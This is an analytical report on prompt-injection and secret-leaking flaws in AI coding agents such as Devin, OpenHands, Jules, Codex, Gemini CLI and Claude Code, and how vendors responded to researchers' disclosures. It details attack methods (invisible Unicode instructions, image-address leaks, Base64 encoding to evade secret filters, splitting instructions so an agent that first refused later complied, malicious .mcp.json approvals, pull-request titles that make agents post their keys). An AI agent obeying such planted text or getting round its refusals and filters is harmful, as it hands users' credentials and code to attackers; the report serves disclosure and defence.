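The entries are also so broad that researchers have little reason to report easily fixed flaws separately. "Data exfiltration by other means" covers both a model that is manipulated by a clever new wording, which nobody knows how to prevent completely, and an agent that opens any web address without asking, which Google could have changed in a day. PromptArmor, for example, did not report its finding separately, so Google may have learned from a public blog post that its own allowlist included webhook.site. A list of specific flaws, each with its own date and status, would keep most of the advantages of the current list, and users could see it get shorter as Google fixed them.

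### Which of the listed issues Google has fixed

Google had not fixed the image leak by mid-2026. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, hid instructions in the title of a web page, which a browser displays only in its tab. The title imitated an error log from a failed software build and gave steps for repairing the build. Antigravity's agent listed the computer's environment variables, extracted a planted key and leaked it in an image address.

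The user in the test was unusually cooperative, telling the agent to do whatever the page said and later approving an action. This hardly matters for judging Google's repairs, because the test shows that the chat window was still loading images from unknown servers seven months after Google listed the problem.

The agent asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" without mentioning the command or the web address. It appears that the model wrote this request in the chat and the user typed "yes". If so, the request was a much weaker safeguard than an approval prompt produced by the program, because planted text can influence what a model writes. Odson and Morris recommend that a prompt show the actual command and destination instead of the model's summary.

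| Antigravity flaw | Google's response | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Key sent in an image address | Known issue | Still worked in June 2026 |
| Key sent with `read_url_content` | Known issue | No confirmed fix |
| Commands run at the model's discretion | Known issue | No confirmed fix |
| Key sent through the browser agent | PromptArmor didn't report it | No confirmed fix |
| Backdoor through a project's rules | Closed as intended, then reopened | No confirmed fix |
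| File search that bypasses Secure Mode | Accepted and paid | Fixed on 28 February 2026 |
| Two later reports by Pillar | Valid, but hard to exploit | Unpatched in July 2026 |

Neither of Google's two original entries has a confirmed fix, although Google may have closed some of the routes without announcing it. Windsurf's position at the end of 2026 is no better. *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, an undated assessment by the security company Adversa AI, still describes an agent that fetches web addresses and loads remote images without approval.

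Google has made some progress in enforcing restrictions on sensitive files. By about August 2026, the command-line version of Antigravity required the agent to ask before reading or changing a .env file. A user named xfox complained on Google's forum, in *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, that Gemini read the file anyway. When Google's staff tried to reproduce this, the agent asked every time. The rule applies to the agent's file-reading tool, but it is unclear whether it also covers terminal commands, which Gemini used to access the .env file in PromptArmor's attack.

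## Cloud agents with internet access: Devin, OpenHands, Jules and Codex

A developer using Windsurf or Antigravity can watch the agent on their own screen, but usually nobody is watching a cloud agent. The developer describes a task, perhaps in a Slack message, and comes back later to review the proposed code. Meanwhile, the agent works on a virtual machine on the vendor's servers. Cloud agents often have no approval prompts, perhaps because a prompt would leave the agent waiting until the developer came back.

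The agent also needs more freedom than one that edits files under supervision. To fix a bug, it may have to download libraries, read documentation and run tests that contact other services. For this it uses a shell, a browser and a network connection, and an attacker can use any of them to send data out. A short allowlist of harmless commands, like Claude Code's, wouldn't be much use to an agent that has to run whatever the task requires.

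Running a coding agent in the cloud protects the developer's own computer. According to PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read any file on the user's computer, while the cloud version is limited to the code files it receives at the start. But many tasks need keys for other services, so users often give those to the cloud agent too.

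### Devin's five outbound channels

Devin has a built-in store for secrets, which become environment variables on its machine. Rehberger tried to steal the secrets, and his slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, list five ways to get them out.

| Channel | What Rehberger demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Shell | Text in a GitHub issue made Devin send its environment variables to an outside server |
| Browser | Devin put the secrets into a web address and opened it |
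| Image | The chat window loaded an image whose address contained the secrets |
| Slack | Devin posted a harmless-looking link that leaked a secret when he clicked it |
| Exposed port | Devin made its own files available at a public web address |

In another browser test, Devin pasted Jira and Slack tokens into a stranger's web page while investigating a GitHub issue. OpenAI had already acted against this trick in Operator, its web-browsing agent, after Rehberger reported it.

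The exposed port is the most unusual of the five. A port is a numbered entry point through which a computer accepts connections. Cognition gave Devin a tool that opens a port to the internet so that users can try a website Devin has built. Rehberger's planted text made Devin start a web server that served its files and publish it with this tool. Devin refused when one page contained all the instructions, but Embrace The Red reports that it complied when he split them between two pages. The instructions on the second page made Devin send him the server's public address through the image leak.

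Someone watching Devin might still have been too late to stop an attack. In a separate attack, Devin downloaded and started malware but soon cancelled it. Rehberger then set up his server to send commands as soon as the malware connected. According to Embrace the Red, those commands could steal secrets within milliseconds.

He reported all this to Cognition in April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days, but had not answered any of his questions about a fix when he published in August. He had recommended that Cognition block outbound connections by default and have the program, not the model, ask for approval before sensitive actions. He also wanted Cognition to tell customers not to connect Devin to a company's private network.

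Cognition has since built the network control but doesn't turn it on by default. Its *Security profiles* describes sets of restrictions that an administrator can apply to Devin's sessions, including an allowlist of servers that covers shell commands, browsing, package downloads and scripts. If an administrator makes a profile mandatory, nobody lower down can loosen it. But every restriction is optional, and a session without a profile runs unrestricted. A company that never creates a profile therefore seems to have the same open network that Rehberger found.

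Even a strict profile probably wouldn't close all five channels. It limits connections from Devin's machine, but the user's browser loads the images in the chat. With the exposed port, the attacker connects to Devin, and it is unclear whether the allowlist affects incoming connections. When an administrator removes a server from the list, a running session keeps its old restrictions until it next wakes or restarts.

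Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* finds that Devin, with its documented default settings, doesn't ask for approval before taking actions. Devin hides secrets in the chat display, but the agent can still send them through the shell or browser.

Cognition says large customers can also run Devin's machine inside their own private cloud network. This lets a company use its own firewall, but it may put a hijacked agent closer to the company's internal systems, a risk Rehberger had warned about.

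### OpenHands: two safeguards that didn't hold

OpenHands, which began as an open-source alternative to Devin called OpenDevin, had similar flaws. Rehberger reported two attacks to All Hands AI on 13 March 2025. In one, a web page made OpenHands leak its GitHub access token through an image in the chat.

The model first refused to look for the token, but it complied when the instructions in the planted text were to find any variable containing a few letters that usually appear near the start of such tokens. OpenHands also hid the token in the output, but this failed when the agent followed planted instructions to encode it in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits. Such filters look for the exact text of a secret, so they are weak protection against an agent that can run programs to rewrite it.

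In the other attack, OpenHands downloaded and ran malware. Embrace the Red reports that an adapted version of ClickFix also worked on OpenHands on the first try. ClickFix is a scam that criminals designed for people, in which a web page persuades visitors to copy and run a command, supposedly to solve a problem.

All Hands AI was slow to respond. A week after the report, Rehberger followed up and got no reply. On 30 March he opened a public issue saying that nobody was triaging security reports, and someone confirmed that the team would look at his. He had hoped to present the flaw and its fix in a talk the next day but dropped it because there was no fix. Embrace the Red records that he also got no answer when he asked in June, after the usual 90 days had passed.

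All Hands AI recommends running the local version in a sandbox, but this doesn't stop the image leak, because the user's own computer requests the image from outside the sandbox. Rehberger advised users to restrict outbound connections with a firewall, which people who run OpenHands themselves can do without waiting for the vendor. He also suggested that All Hands AI build such a control into the product. Neither reported issue has a confirmed fix.

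### Jules and the hidden characters

Google's Jules had the same basic problems. According to Willison's summary of two of Rehberger's three posts about it, Jules leaked data through images and a tool for reading websites, and its machine had unrestricted internet access. The third post describes how Gemini, the model behind Jules, follows invisible instructions.

These instructions are written in "tag" characters, invisible Unicode characters that correspond to ordinary letters. Rehberger created a GitHub issue whose visible text asked for a harmless comment in the code. The hidden text told Jules to add another function, compile the program and run it. Jules included these steps in its plan, approved the plan automatically and carried it out. The hidden text didn't work every time, but Rehberger expected success rates to rise with better models and better wording.

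A new feature, "GitHub issues integration", made this attack easier. Google announced it in *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* when it took Jules out of beta, shortly before Rehberger's posts. A developer could now assign an issue to Jules by labelling it, and Jules then copied the issue's whole text, including the invisible part. The developer could find the hidden instructions by expanding the steps of the plan, but Jules might already have run them by then.

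Rehberger first reported the weakness on 22 February 2024, when Google's chat product was still new. Google accepted it as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Models at the time were less capable, but Embrace the Red reports that those from Gemini 2.5 onwards frequently followed hidden instructions. The flaw became more serious as the models improved, so a team that had judged it minor in 2024 would have needed to reassess it.

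He reported the effect on Jules on 26 May 2025. Google later asked to see his posts before publication. He sent them a week in advance, but he had not heard of a fix when the hidden-character post appeared. In December 2025, 22 months after the first report, his slides still described the problem as unaddressed in Gemini itself. According to Embrace The Red, every product built on Gemini has the same weakness, although a product's developers could remove the hidden characters on their own.

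Removing tag characters would affect users very little, because they have few legitimate uses today, mainly in some flag emoji such as Scotland's. A coding agent could do without those emoji, or a filter could make an exception for them.

### Codex: a closed network with a leaky option

In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the agent had no internet access while it worked until June 2025, when OpenAI added it as an option that is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that a setup script, written in advance, first downloads the libraries a project needs, and the network then closes before the agent starts work. With access off, text planted in an issue can still mislead the agent, but the agent has no connection through which to send a key.

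Willison called this approach sensible. Rehberger's slides recommend Codex as an example of how to limit outbound connections, although he had found a serious weakness in one of its settings.

Users who turn on internet access can allow all domains, write their own list or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset had 71 domains, mostly sites where developers download software. One was azure.com. Microsoft's Azure service rents out servers, and customers can give them names that end in azure.com. Rehberger rented one and put instructions in a GitHub issue. When he asked Codex to investigate the issue, it downloaded his program from GitHub, which was also on the list, and ran it. The program connected to his server, and he could then control the machine Codex was running on and read its environment variables.

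OpenAI's rejection of this report is partly defensible, because OpenAI had warned about the risk in its documentation and given an example in which a GitHub issue makes Codex send out the latest code change. A user who reads this warning and then chooses "All (unrestricted)" has accepted a clearly described risk.

The decision is harder to defend for "Common dependencies". Someone who picks that preset has chosen to restrict access and will probably assume it blocks servers run by strangers. Much the same flaw in Anthropic's list for Claude Code, involving huggingface.co, received a CVE. In Codex, though, the weakness matters only after the user turns on the network and selects the list.

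OpenAI asks for feedback on the list in its documentation, but it hasn't acted on this feedback. The list still has 71 domains, including azure.com, which also appears in the later Chinese version of the page, *智能体互联网访问*. In May 2026 PromptArmor wrote that Rehberger's attack "remains viable today" and rated the preset high risk.

OpenAI offers another restriction, which blocks all web requests except the types normally used to fetch information. This makes it harder to upload a large file, but an agent can still put a short key into the address of a page it fetches.

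| Product | Network access by default | Latest known status of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Apparently open unless an administrator restricts it | Acknowledged in April 2025, follow-up questions unanswered; no confirmed fix |
| OpenHands | No built-in limit in August 2025 | No confirmed fix |
| Jules | Unrestricted in August 2025 | No confirmed fix; Gemini still followed hidden text in December 2025 |
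| Codex | Off while the agent works | Closed as "Not Applicable", azure.com still listed |

### Would a fix make the product useless?

Willison inferred his point about usefulness from the pattern of reported vulnerabilities going unfixed, and concluded that some of these systems are "simply insecure as designed". Cognition and All Hands AI gave Rehberger no reasons, so it is unclear whether they considered how a fix would affect usefulness.

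The argument is strongest when an agent has both a shell and network access, because an agent that can run any program and reach any server can send out anything it has read. Both abilities are part of what customers pay for. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex internet access not working*, a developer complained that tests failed because Codex couldn't reach the outside service they were meant to check. Another had turned on internet access and still got the same error. Someone suggested an extra setting that sends the requests through a proxy, and a participant said it would help to document this.

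But Codex was on sale before its agent could use the internet, so a coding agent is clearly useful offline. The setup phase also covers one of the most common reasons for needing a connection, downloading libraries. Without internet access, the agent mainly loses the ability to look things up, install something it didn't expect to need, or test code against a live service.

The argument doesn't work well for the smaller channels. Devin could write code just as well if its chat window didn't load images from unknown servers. It could also ask before using its tool for opening a port to the internet, since that tool is meant to let a person look at the result. Cognition had already closed one channel of this kind. Slack usually previews links, which would have leaked the secret without a click, but Embrace the Red found that previews didn't load for links posted by Devin. Google could likewise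 have filtered out the hidden characters.

Usefulness may explain why Devin and Jules had an open network, but not why their makers didn't fix the easier flaws. It doesn't explain Cognition's silence either, because a vendor that accepts a risk can say so in one email, as OpenAI did.

### What the compromises cost

Several vendors now offer a setting between full network access and none, most commonly a list of allowed domains. GitHub turns one on by default for Copilot's cloud agent. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The developer can then add the domain and run the task again, so a block mainly delays the task. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a similar setting in Kiro's web version, between minimal access and the open internet.

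GitHub acknowledges that its firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and that "sophisticated attacks" may get around it.

Choosing which domains to allow is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* publishes the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The list includes azure.com without its subdomains, so it doesn't cover Rehberger's server. But it allows every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage or a server. Anthropic also sends traffic through a proxy that is supposed to stop malicious requests, though the proxy would have to distinguish an attacker's storage from a developer's own. A shorter list would be safer, but many projects store files on amazonaws.com or download software from it.

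An allowlist can fail to prevent leaks even when its services are well chosen. PromptArmor describes an attack on another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, in which planted text included the attacker's Anthropic API key. The agent used that key to upload the victim's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, so every request went to a trusted server. To prevent this with an allowlist alone, a user would have to exclude every service that accepts uploads from the public, which would rule out much of what developers use.

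A second compromise is to keep keys off the agent's machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a user can store a key as a "network secret". The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the virtual machine adds it, but only for servers the user has named. Because the key is never on the agent's machine, planted text can't make the agent leak it. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he wanted a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, and network secrets partly provide that.

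This approach stops some ordinary tools from working. Anthropic handles GitHub credentials in a similar way, and a script that reads the GitHub token gets only a placeholder. The proxy also blocks one of GitHub's two APIs, so the usual commands for working with issues and pull requests fail, and the agent has to use the other API. Network secrets work only for services that accept connections from the public internet, which excludes many internal company systems.

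The proxy protects keys but not source code, which the agent has to read. A hijacked agent can also still use the key through the proxy, for instance to delete data from the service that the key unlocks. Users therefore also need a domain list, and should give the agent a key with few permissions.

Another drawback of Devin's profiles is that someone has to be available. When the allowlist blocks a server that Devin needs, the agent requests access, and a user can approve it for that session. Users therefore lose part of the advantage of leaving the agent to work alone. Planted text could also make Devin request access to the attacker's server and give a plausible reason. A mandatory profile prevents users from approving anything outside the company's list, but a legitimate task may then have to wait for an administrator.

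Cognition sells these restrictions to companies as a feature, so it evidently thinks Devin is still worth using with them. This weakens the argument that an agent like Devin needs an open network. There is still a case for making an open network the default, because new customers would otherwise run into blocked requests before they had seen what the product could do.

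## When the user has clicked "trust": Claude Code and Gemini CLI

An agent that runs on a developer's own machine usually asks before doing something risky, so its maker can answer a report by pointing out that the user approved the action. Windsurf did this when it referred Tenable to its trust dialog. A program that does what its user approved seems to be working properly, but users can only approve what they know about. Reports on two command-line agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, show how much people disagree about what a user's approval covers.

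### Gemini CLI: the user approved a different command

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security company Tracebit reported a way to make it send out a developer's secrets. The attack began with a README file that hid instructions for the model in the full text of the GNU General Public License, one of the most common software licences. An experienced developer recognises the licence from its first few words and stops reading before the instructions, but the model reads on and reaches them.

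In Tracebit's demonstration, the developer only asked about the project. The planted text made the agent request permission to run `grep` to search the README for setup instructions. Gemini CLI let users approve a command for the rest of the session, and Tracebit expected many to do so because a search often takes several attempts. The agent then issued a second line that began with `grep` and then sent all the environment variables to an outside server. Gemini CLI checked only the first part of the line against the list of approved commands, so it ran the whole line without asking.

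Gemini CLI displayed each command it ran, which might have exposed the attack, so Tracebit put a long run of spaces in the middle of the command to push the harmful part out of view. The developer typed two messages, saw nothing unusual, and lost every key in those variables. The attack would also have been hard to discover later, because the program's logs seemed to record the user's messages but not the agent's commands.

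Google first rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity, on scales where lower numbers are more serious. On 23 July it raised the rating to P1 and S1, and on 25 July it released a fix in version 0.1.14, 28 days after the report. Several other people had found the faulty command check in the meantime. The fixed version shows the whole command and asks the user to approve each additional program in it.

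Google also gave Tracebit a statement about its threat model, saying that the program's security centres on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing" and that anyone who works without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning. Tracebit had seen the warning, but replied that "no sandbox" is the default. If most users never turn the sandbox on, they don't have the protection Google described.

Google could have used that statement to decline the report, since the user had approved `grep` and ignored a red warning. It fixed the flaw anyway, presumably because the user had agreed to a text search and had no way of noticing that something else ran, and because the repair was well understood. Tracebit could not make the attack work on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both of which it found analysed commands more carefully.

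### TrustFall: one key press starts the attacker's program

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, Adversa AI, May 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code that needs only two small JSON files. The first, `.mcp.json`, lists a project's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for these servers, but the second file, the project's own Claude Code settings, can approve them in advance. An attacker who publishes a repository can include both files.

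A developer downloads the repository, starts Claude Code and sees the trust dialog, with "Yes, I trust this folder" already selected. Pressing Enter starts the attacker's program with the same permissions as the developer's account. The program can read keys and source code from any other project on the machine and keep a connection open to the attacker. Claude Code then shows its normal prompt, with no sign that anything else is running.

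This attack starts a program before the model has read anything, so it involves no prompt injection, and a model that recognises every planted instruction wouldn't stop it. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the agent's actions, presumably wouldn't stop it either, because the agent hasn't taken any. The attacker can also write the whole program inside `.mcp.json`, which leaves no suspicious script for a scanner to find.

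Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything a project configures. In Anthropic's view, a user who accepts the dialog has consented to the whole configuration, including both files, so the boundary is working as designed if a program starts afterwards.

### Before the click and after it

Anthropic had accepted a report about the same two files seven months earlier. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how two researchers at the security company Check Point set up a project that approved its own MCP server, then started Claude Code. The server's command opened Calculator on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed the flaw within 19 days and published it as CVE-2025-59536. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists a severity of 8.7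 under CVSS version 4, which rates the flaw as more serious than Claude Code's DNS leak.

In the 2025 case the attacker's program ran before the user pressed a key to answer the trust prompt, and in the 2026 case it ran just after. Anthropic has applied this distinction fairly consistently, with one exception.

| Report on Claude Code | When the project's settings or code took effect | Anthropic's response |
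|---|---|---|
| Hooks, reported July 2025 | After "Yes, proceed" | Clearer warning and an advisory |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Before the user answered | Fixed in version 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2025-65099 | Before the user answered | Fixed in version 1.0.39 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Before the user answered | Fixed in December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | The project skipped the dialog | Fixed in version 2.1.53 |
| TrustFall | After "Yes, I trust this folder" | Declined |

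MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how a project's plugins for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript libraries, could run before the user accepted the trust dialog. In CVE-2026-33068, according to Utevsky, a project could make Claude Code skip the trust dialog by turning on the mode that skips approval prompts.

CVE-2026-21852 could leak a developer's Anthropic API key, the password-like code that identifies a paying customer. A project's settings could change the server to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code sent several requests containing the key while the trust dialog was still on the screen. An attacker who had named their own server in the settings would receive the key even if the developer then refused to trust the folder.

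A thief could do more with the key than spend the developer's credit. Colleagues who share a workspace on Anthropic's platform also share its stored files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one stolen key gave access to all of those files. Anthropic doesn't let users download uploaded files, so the researchers asked Claude to make a copy, which they could download because it counted as a file Claude had created.

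The published accounts of the fix disagree. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has accepted the dialog, whereas Utevsky reports that projects can no longer change this setting at all. If Anthropic only delayed the requests, a hostile project could still receive the key once the user clicked "yes", and by Anthropic's reasoning the user would have consented to it.

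### The exception: a report about consent that Anthropic accepted

Check Point's first report, on hooks, is the exception. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. A project can define them in its settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu defined a hook to open Calculator at startup. When they clicked "Yes, proceed" in the trust dialog, Calculator opened without another prompt.

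Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability, although by its later reasoning the boundary was working as designed. It worked on the fix with Check Point for about five weeks and published an advisory on 29 August 2025. Hooks still ran after the user clicked "yes", but Anthropic made the dialog clearer by warning that a project's files could execute commands and mentioning `.mcp.json` by name.

The wording the user saw was different in TrustFall. The dialog that Check Point tested in July 2025 described Claude Code as executing files "with your permission". The researchers took this to mean that another prompt would follow, as it did for ordinary commands, but the hook ran without the prompt that the dialog had seemed to promise. Anthropic has since dropped those words. The version that Utevsky tested tells users that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", which is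 vaguer and harder for later behaviour to contradict.

### What users agree to

Utevsky objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to, though he doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to decide where its boundary lies. The question in the dialog is whether this is "a project you created or one you trust", and he thinks a reasonable person would assume that this refers to the code in the folder. Few would guess that agreeing also starts a program that can read their keys elsewhere on the machine.

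Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and users could trust the folder while leaving its MCP servers off. Anthropic had apparently written the warning in response to Check Point. Version 2.1 replaced it with the general question and removed the option to trust the folder without its servers. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter dialog that more people would read, but the change undid much of an earlier security fix.

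Utevsky also compares this with how Claude Code handles another dangerous setting. If a project tries to turn off approval prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" selected by default. That setting only lets the model use its normal tools without asking, so the model would still have to take a harmful action. The settings used in TrustFall run the attacker's program directly, yet users get no second warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. This explains why the red warning exists, but not why the settings with the more direct route to harm should have fewer layers.

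After Anthropic replied, Adversa tried the same attack on three other command-line agents. All three started the project's servers as soon as the user accepted the dialog.

| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists each server | Option already selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

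Google's agent now has the most informative dialog of the four. Its list of servers probably still wouldn't stop a careful attacker, because the attacker chooses the names it shows. Utevsky's example is called "linter", after a common kind of tool that checks code for mistakes. To recognise the attack, a user would have to see the command behind the name and understand it.

Adversa concluded that this was an industry-wide convention, and that researchers can't privately report a convention to a vendor. That conclusion is a little too convenient, because Google, Microsoft and the makers of Cursor might each have answered differently from Anthropic. Their answers would have shown how widely vendors share Anthropic's view of consent.

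### Runs in which nobody sees a dialog

Companies also run Claude Code automatically, for instance to review each proposed code change. These runs show no trust dialog because nobody is there to answer it. Anthropic stated in an earlier version of its documentation that Claude Code turns off trust verification in such runs. Anthropic's add-on for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automatic jobs, also automatically approved a project's MCP servers, so the attacker needed only one of the two files.

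Utevsky tested this on a repository that Adversa owned. Seconds after the job started, his server received all of the job's environment variables, including a key he had planted.

The consent argument is weakest for automated runs. They show no trust dialog, so if that dialog is the boundary for everything a project configures, these runs have no boundary. The company's decision to run the agent on proposed changes could be called consent, but someone made it once, perhaps months earlier, and a stranger who later submits a change chooses which program runs.

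### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic has continued to restrict what can happen before the user answers the trust prompt. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) lists a security fix from March 2026 for a fault that silently turned on every server in `.mcp.json` the first time someone ran the program. Since version 2.1.207, which is later than the one Adversa tested, Claude Code also ignores approvals in a project's local settings file until the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic's release notes for late October and early November 2026 contain more changes of this kind, including one that makes a code-review command check for trust before it runs Git, the program that tracks changes to the code.

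None of these changes affects what happens after the user answers "yes". Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 states that "a cloned repository can't approve its own servers", but the rest of the sentence limits this to folders that the user hasn't trusted. This clearly implies that the project's approvals count once the user has pressed Enter, as they did in May. TrustFall therefore appears to still work, at least in the interactive program.

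### How people answer approval prompts

The consent argument depends largely on whether people think before they click. The best figures on this come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

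A high approval rate proves little, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

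These numbers probably understate somewhat how careful people are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't hurt their own projects or employer, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But even if real developers were three times as alert, most would still approve the dangerous command.

Anthropic's figures are for prompts about single actions. The trust dialog appears only once per folder, so a developer hasn't just answered fifty others like it. But testers approved dangerous commands even when the prompt showed them, and the trust dialog doesn't show any. Fatigue also seems to be only part of the problem, since five out of six people missed the dangerous command early in a session.

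However, Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than safety, but they show that developers read a question when it concerns something they care about and can judge. This gives some support to Adversa's proposal for a separate dialog about MCP servers, which would at least ask about something specific, although it would also add another prompt to click through.

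Anthropic has made much the same distinction as Adversa when writing about its own software. Auto mode's checker missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but too readily treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic faulted the checker for not verifying that the approval was "consent for the blast radius of the action", meaning all the damage the action could do. Pressing Enter in the trust dialog is a similarly loose form of approval.

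Anthropic treats a user who trusts a folder as having accepted the risk, but it has also measured how rarely people catch a dangerous command. These positions are compatible if consent only settles who is responsible, just as a signed contract is valid even if the signer skipped the small print. In that case the trust dialog serves as a disclaimer, and Anthropic can't expect it to protect many users.

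### The charge of normalising unsafe design

In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger complains that vendors pass responsibility to users and rely on a model's output for security. He calls getting used to such risks the "normalization of deviance", a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Willison (2025) notes that people have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on this kind of failure.

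Only half of that charge applies to TrustFall. Responsibility does pass to the user, but nobody is relying on a model, since the attack would work just as well in a program without one. The other half applies better to auto mode, where a model's judgement replaces the user's. But Anthropic published the checker's error rates and advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, which suggests it hasn't stopped noticing the risk.

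The habit Vaughan described is easier to find among users. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts turned off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these people have presumably had no trouble so far, which is why such a habit grows. Users chose this themselves, but vendors designed the prompts that so many of them wanted to be rid of.

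### The best case for the vendors

Opening a hostile project was dangerous long before there were coding agents. Installing a project's libraries, building it or testing it can run scripts that the project's authors wrote. The Yarn flaw came from an ordinary development tool, as did one that Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes. In that case, a project's Git settings could start an attacker's program before the user had clicked "trust". Utevsky acknowledges that developers have long treated opening a project as consent to whatever it runs.

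If Anthropic blocked the settings used in TrustFall, an attacker could put the same program into the project's tests and wait for someone to run them. The developer would be a little safer, but the project would be just as malicious. The settings are also useful because, as Donenfeld and Vanunu explain, they let everyone on a team have the same connections to databases and other services without setting them up one by one. A vendor also has to draw the line somewhere, and "nothing runs before the user answers" is a rule that researchers can test and engineers can enforce. A rule that "users must understand what they agree to" would be harder to apply, because people could keep arguing about whether a user had understood.

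I find this persuasive for a developer who was going to build and run the project anyway.

The argument that the user chose to trust the folder is weaker when the user starts the agent to find out whether the project is safe. Tracebit gives the examples of a developer looking over an open-source library and an interviewer reading a job candidate's code. In Claude Code, as in Windsurf, neither of them can use the agent without trusting the folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes this as having "no middle ground". Claude Code versions before 2.1 offered a partial one, because users could trust a folder but keep its servers off.

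The comparison with older tools also assumes that the user is trusting the project in its current state, but a folder can change after the user trusts it. Immersive Labs gives the example of a maintainer who reasonably trusts their own repository and months later uses Claude Code there to review changes from strangers. Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code saves the user's answer for each folder. If one of those changes adds the two files, the maintainer may never see another dialog, even though they agreed to trust code they had written themselves.

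Adversa's main proposal would deal with most of this with little inconvenience. Claude Code would accept approvals for MCP servers only from settings stored outside the project, so each member of a team that wants shared servers would opt in once. Developers can already get a similar effect in Claude Code's managed settings, which a project can't override, by turning off `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and listing the servers they allow. Utevsky expects few people to do this on their own machines, since most install a tool and accept its defaults.

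## Bounties without public warnings: agents that run in GitHub Actions

A project's maintainers set up GitHub Actions by writing a workflow, a file that specifies which job GitHub runs and when. Some workflows start a coding agent whenever a stranger opens an issue or a pull request. Researchers showed that a stranger could use this to make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub publish their own credentials. All three companies paid for the reports, but none had issued a CVE or an advisory by the time the researchers published their findings.

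### How an agent posts its own keys

The agent needs an API key to use its model and often a GitHub token to write comments, and the job passes both to it as environment variables. Suppose a stranger opens a pull request whose title tells the agent to list the running programs and their environment variables, and to report the result as a security finding. The workflow copies the title into the agent's prompt, the agent follows the instructions, and the workflow posts its review, including the keys, as a comment that the attacker can read. Because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen keys, the attacker needs no server, and a firewall that allows connections only to GitHub wouldn't stop the attack.

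Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, first found the flaw in an Anthropic product. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. The name is a play on "command and control", the usual term for the system an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers.

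Only some projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, which is a copy of the repository that an outsider controls. But maintainers can choose a trigger that provides the secrets, and Guan notes that some do.

### What each vendor decided

Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic add-on that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It put each pull request's title into the prompt unchanged and didn't restrict which tools the agent could use. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan reported this in October 2025 and demonstrated it with a harmless command that prints the user's name. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal keys, and he showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

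Anthropic then blocked `ps`, the command Guan had used to list the running programs. Guan objects to the design of this fix because another ordinary command can read the same information from system files, though he told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full bypass. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* also reports his view that a review agent should have only the tools it needs.

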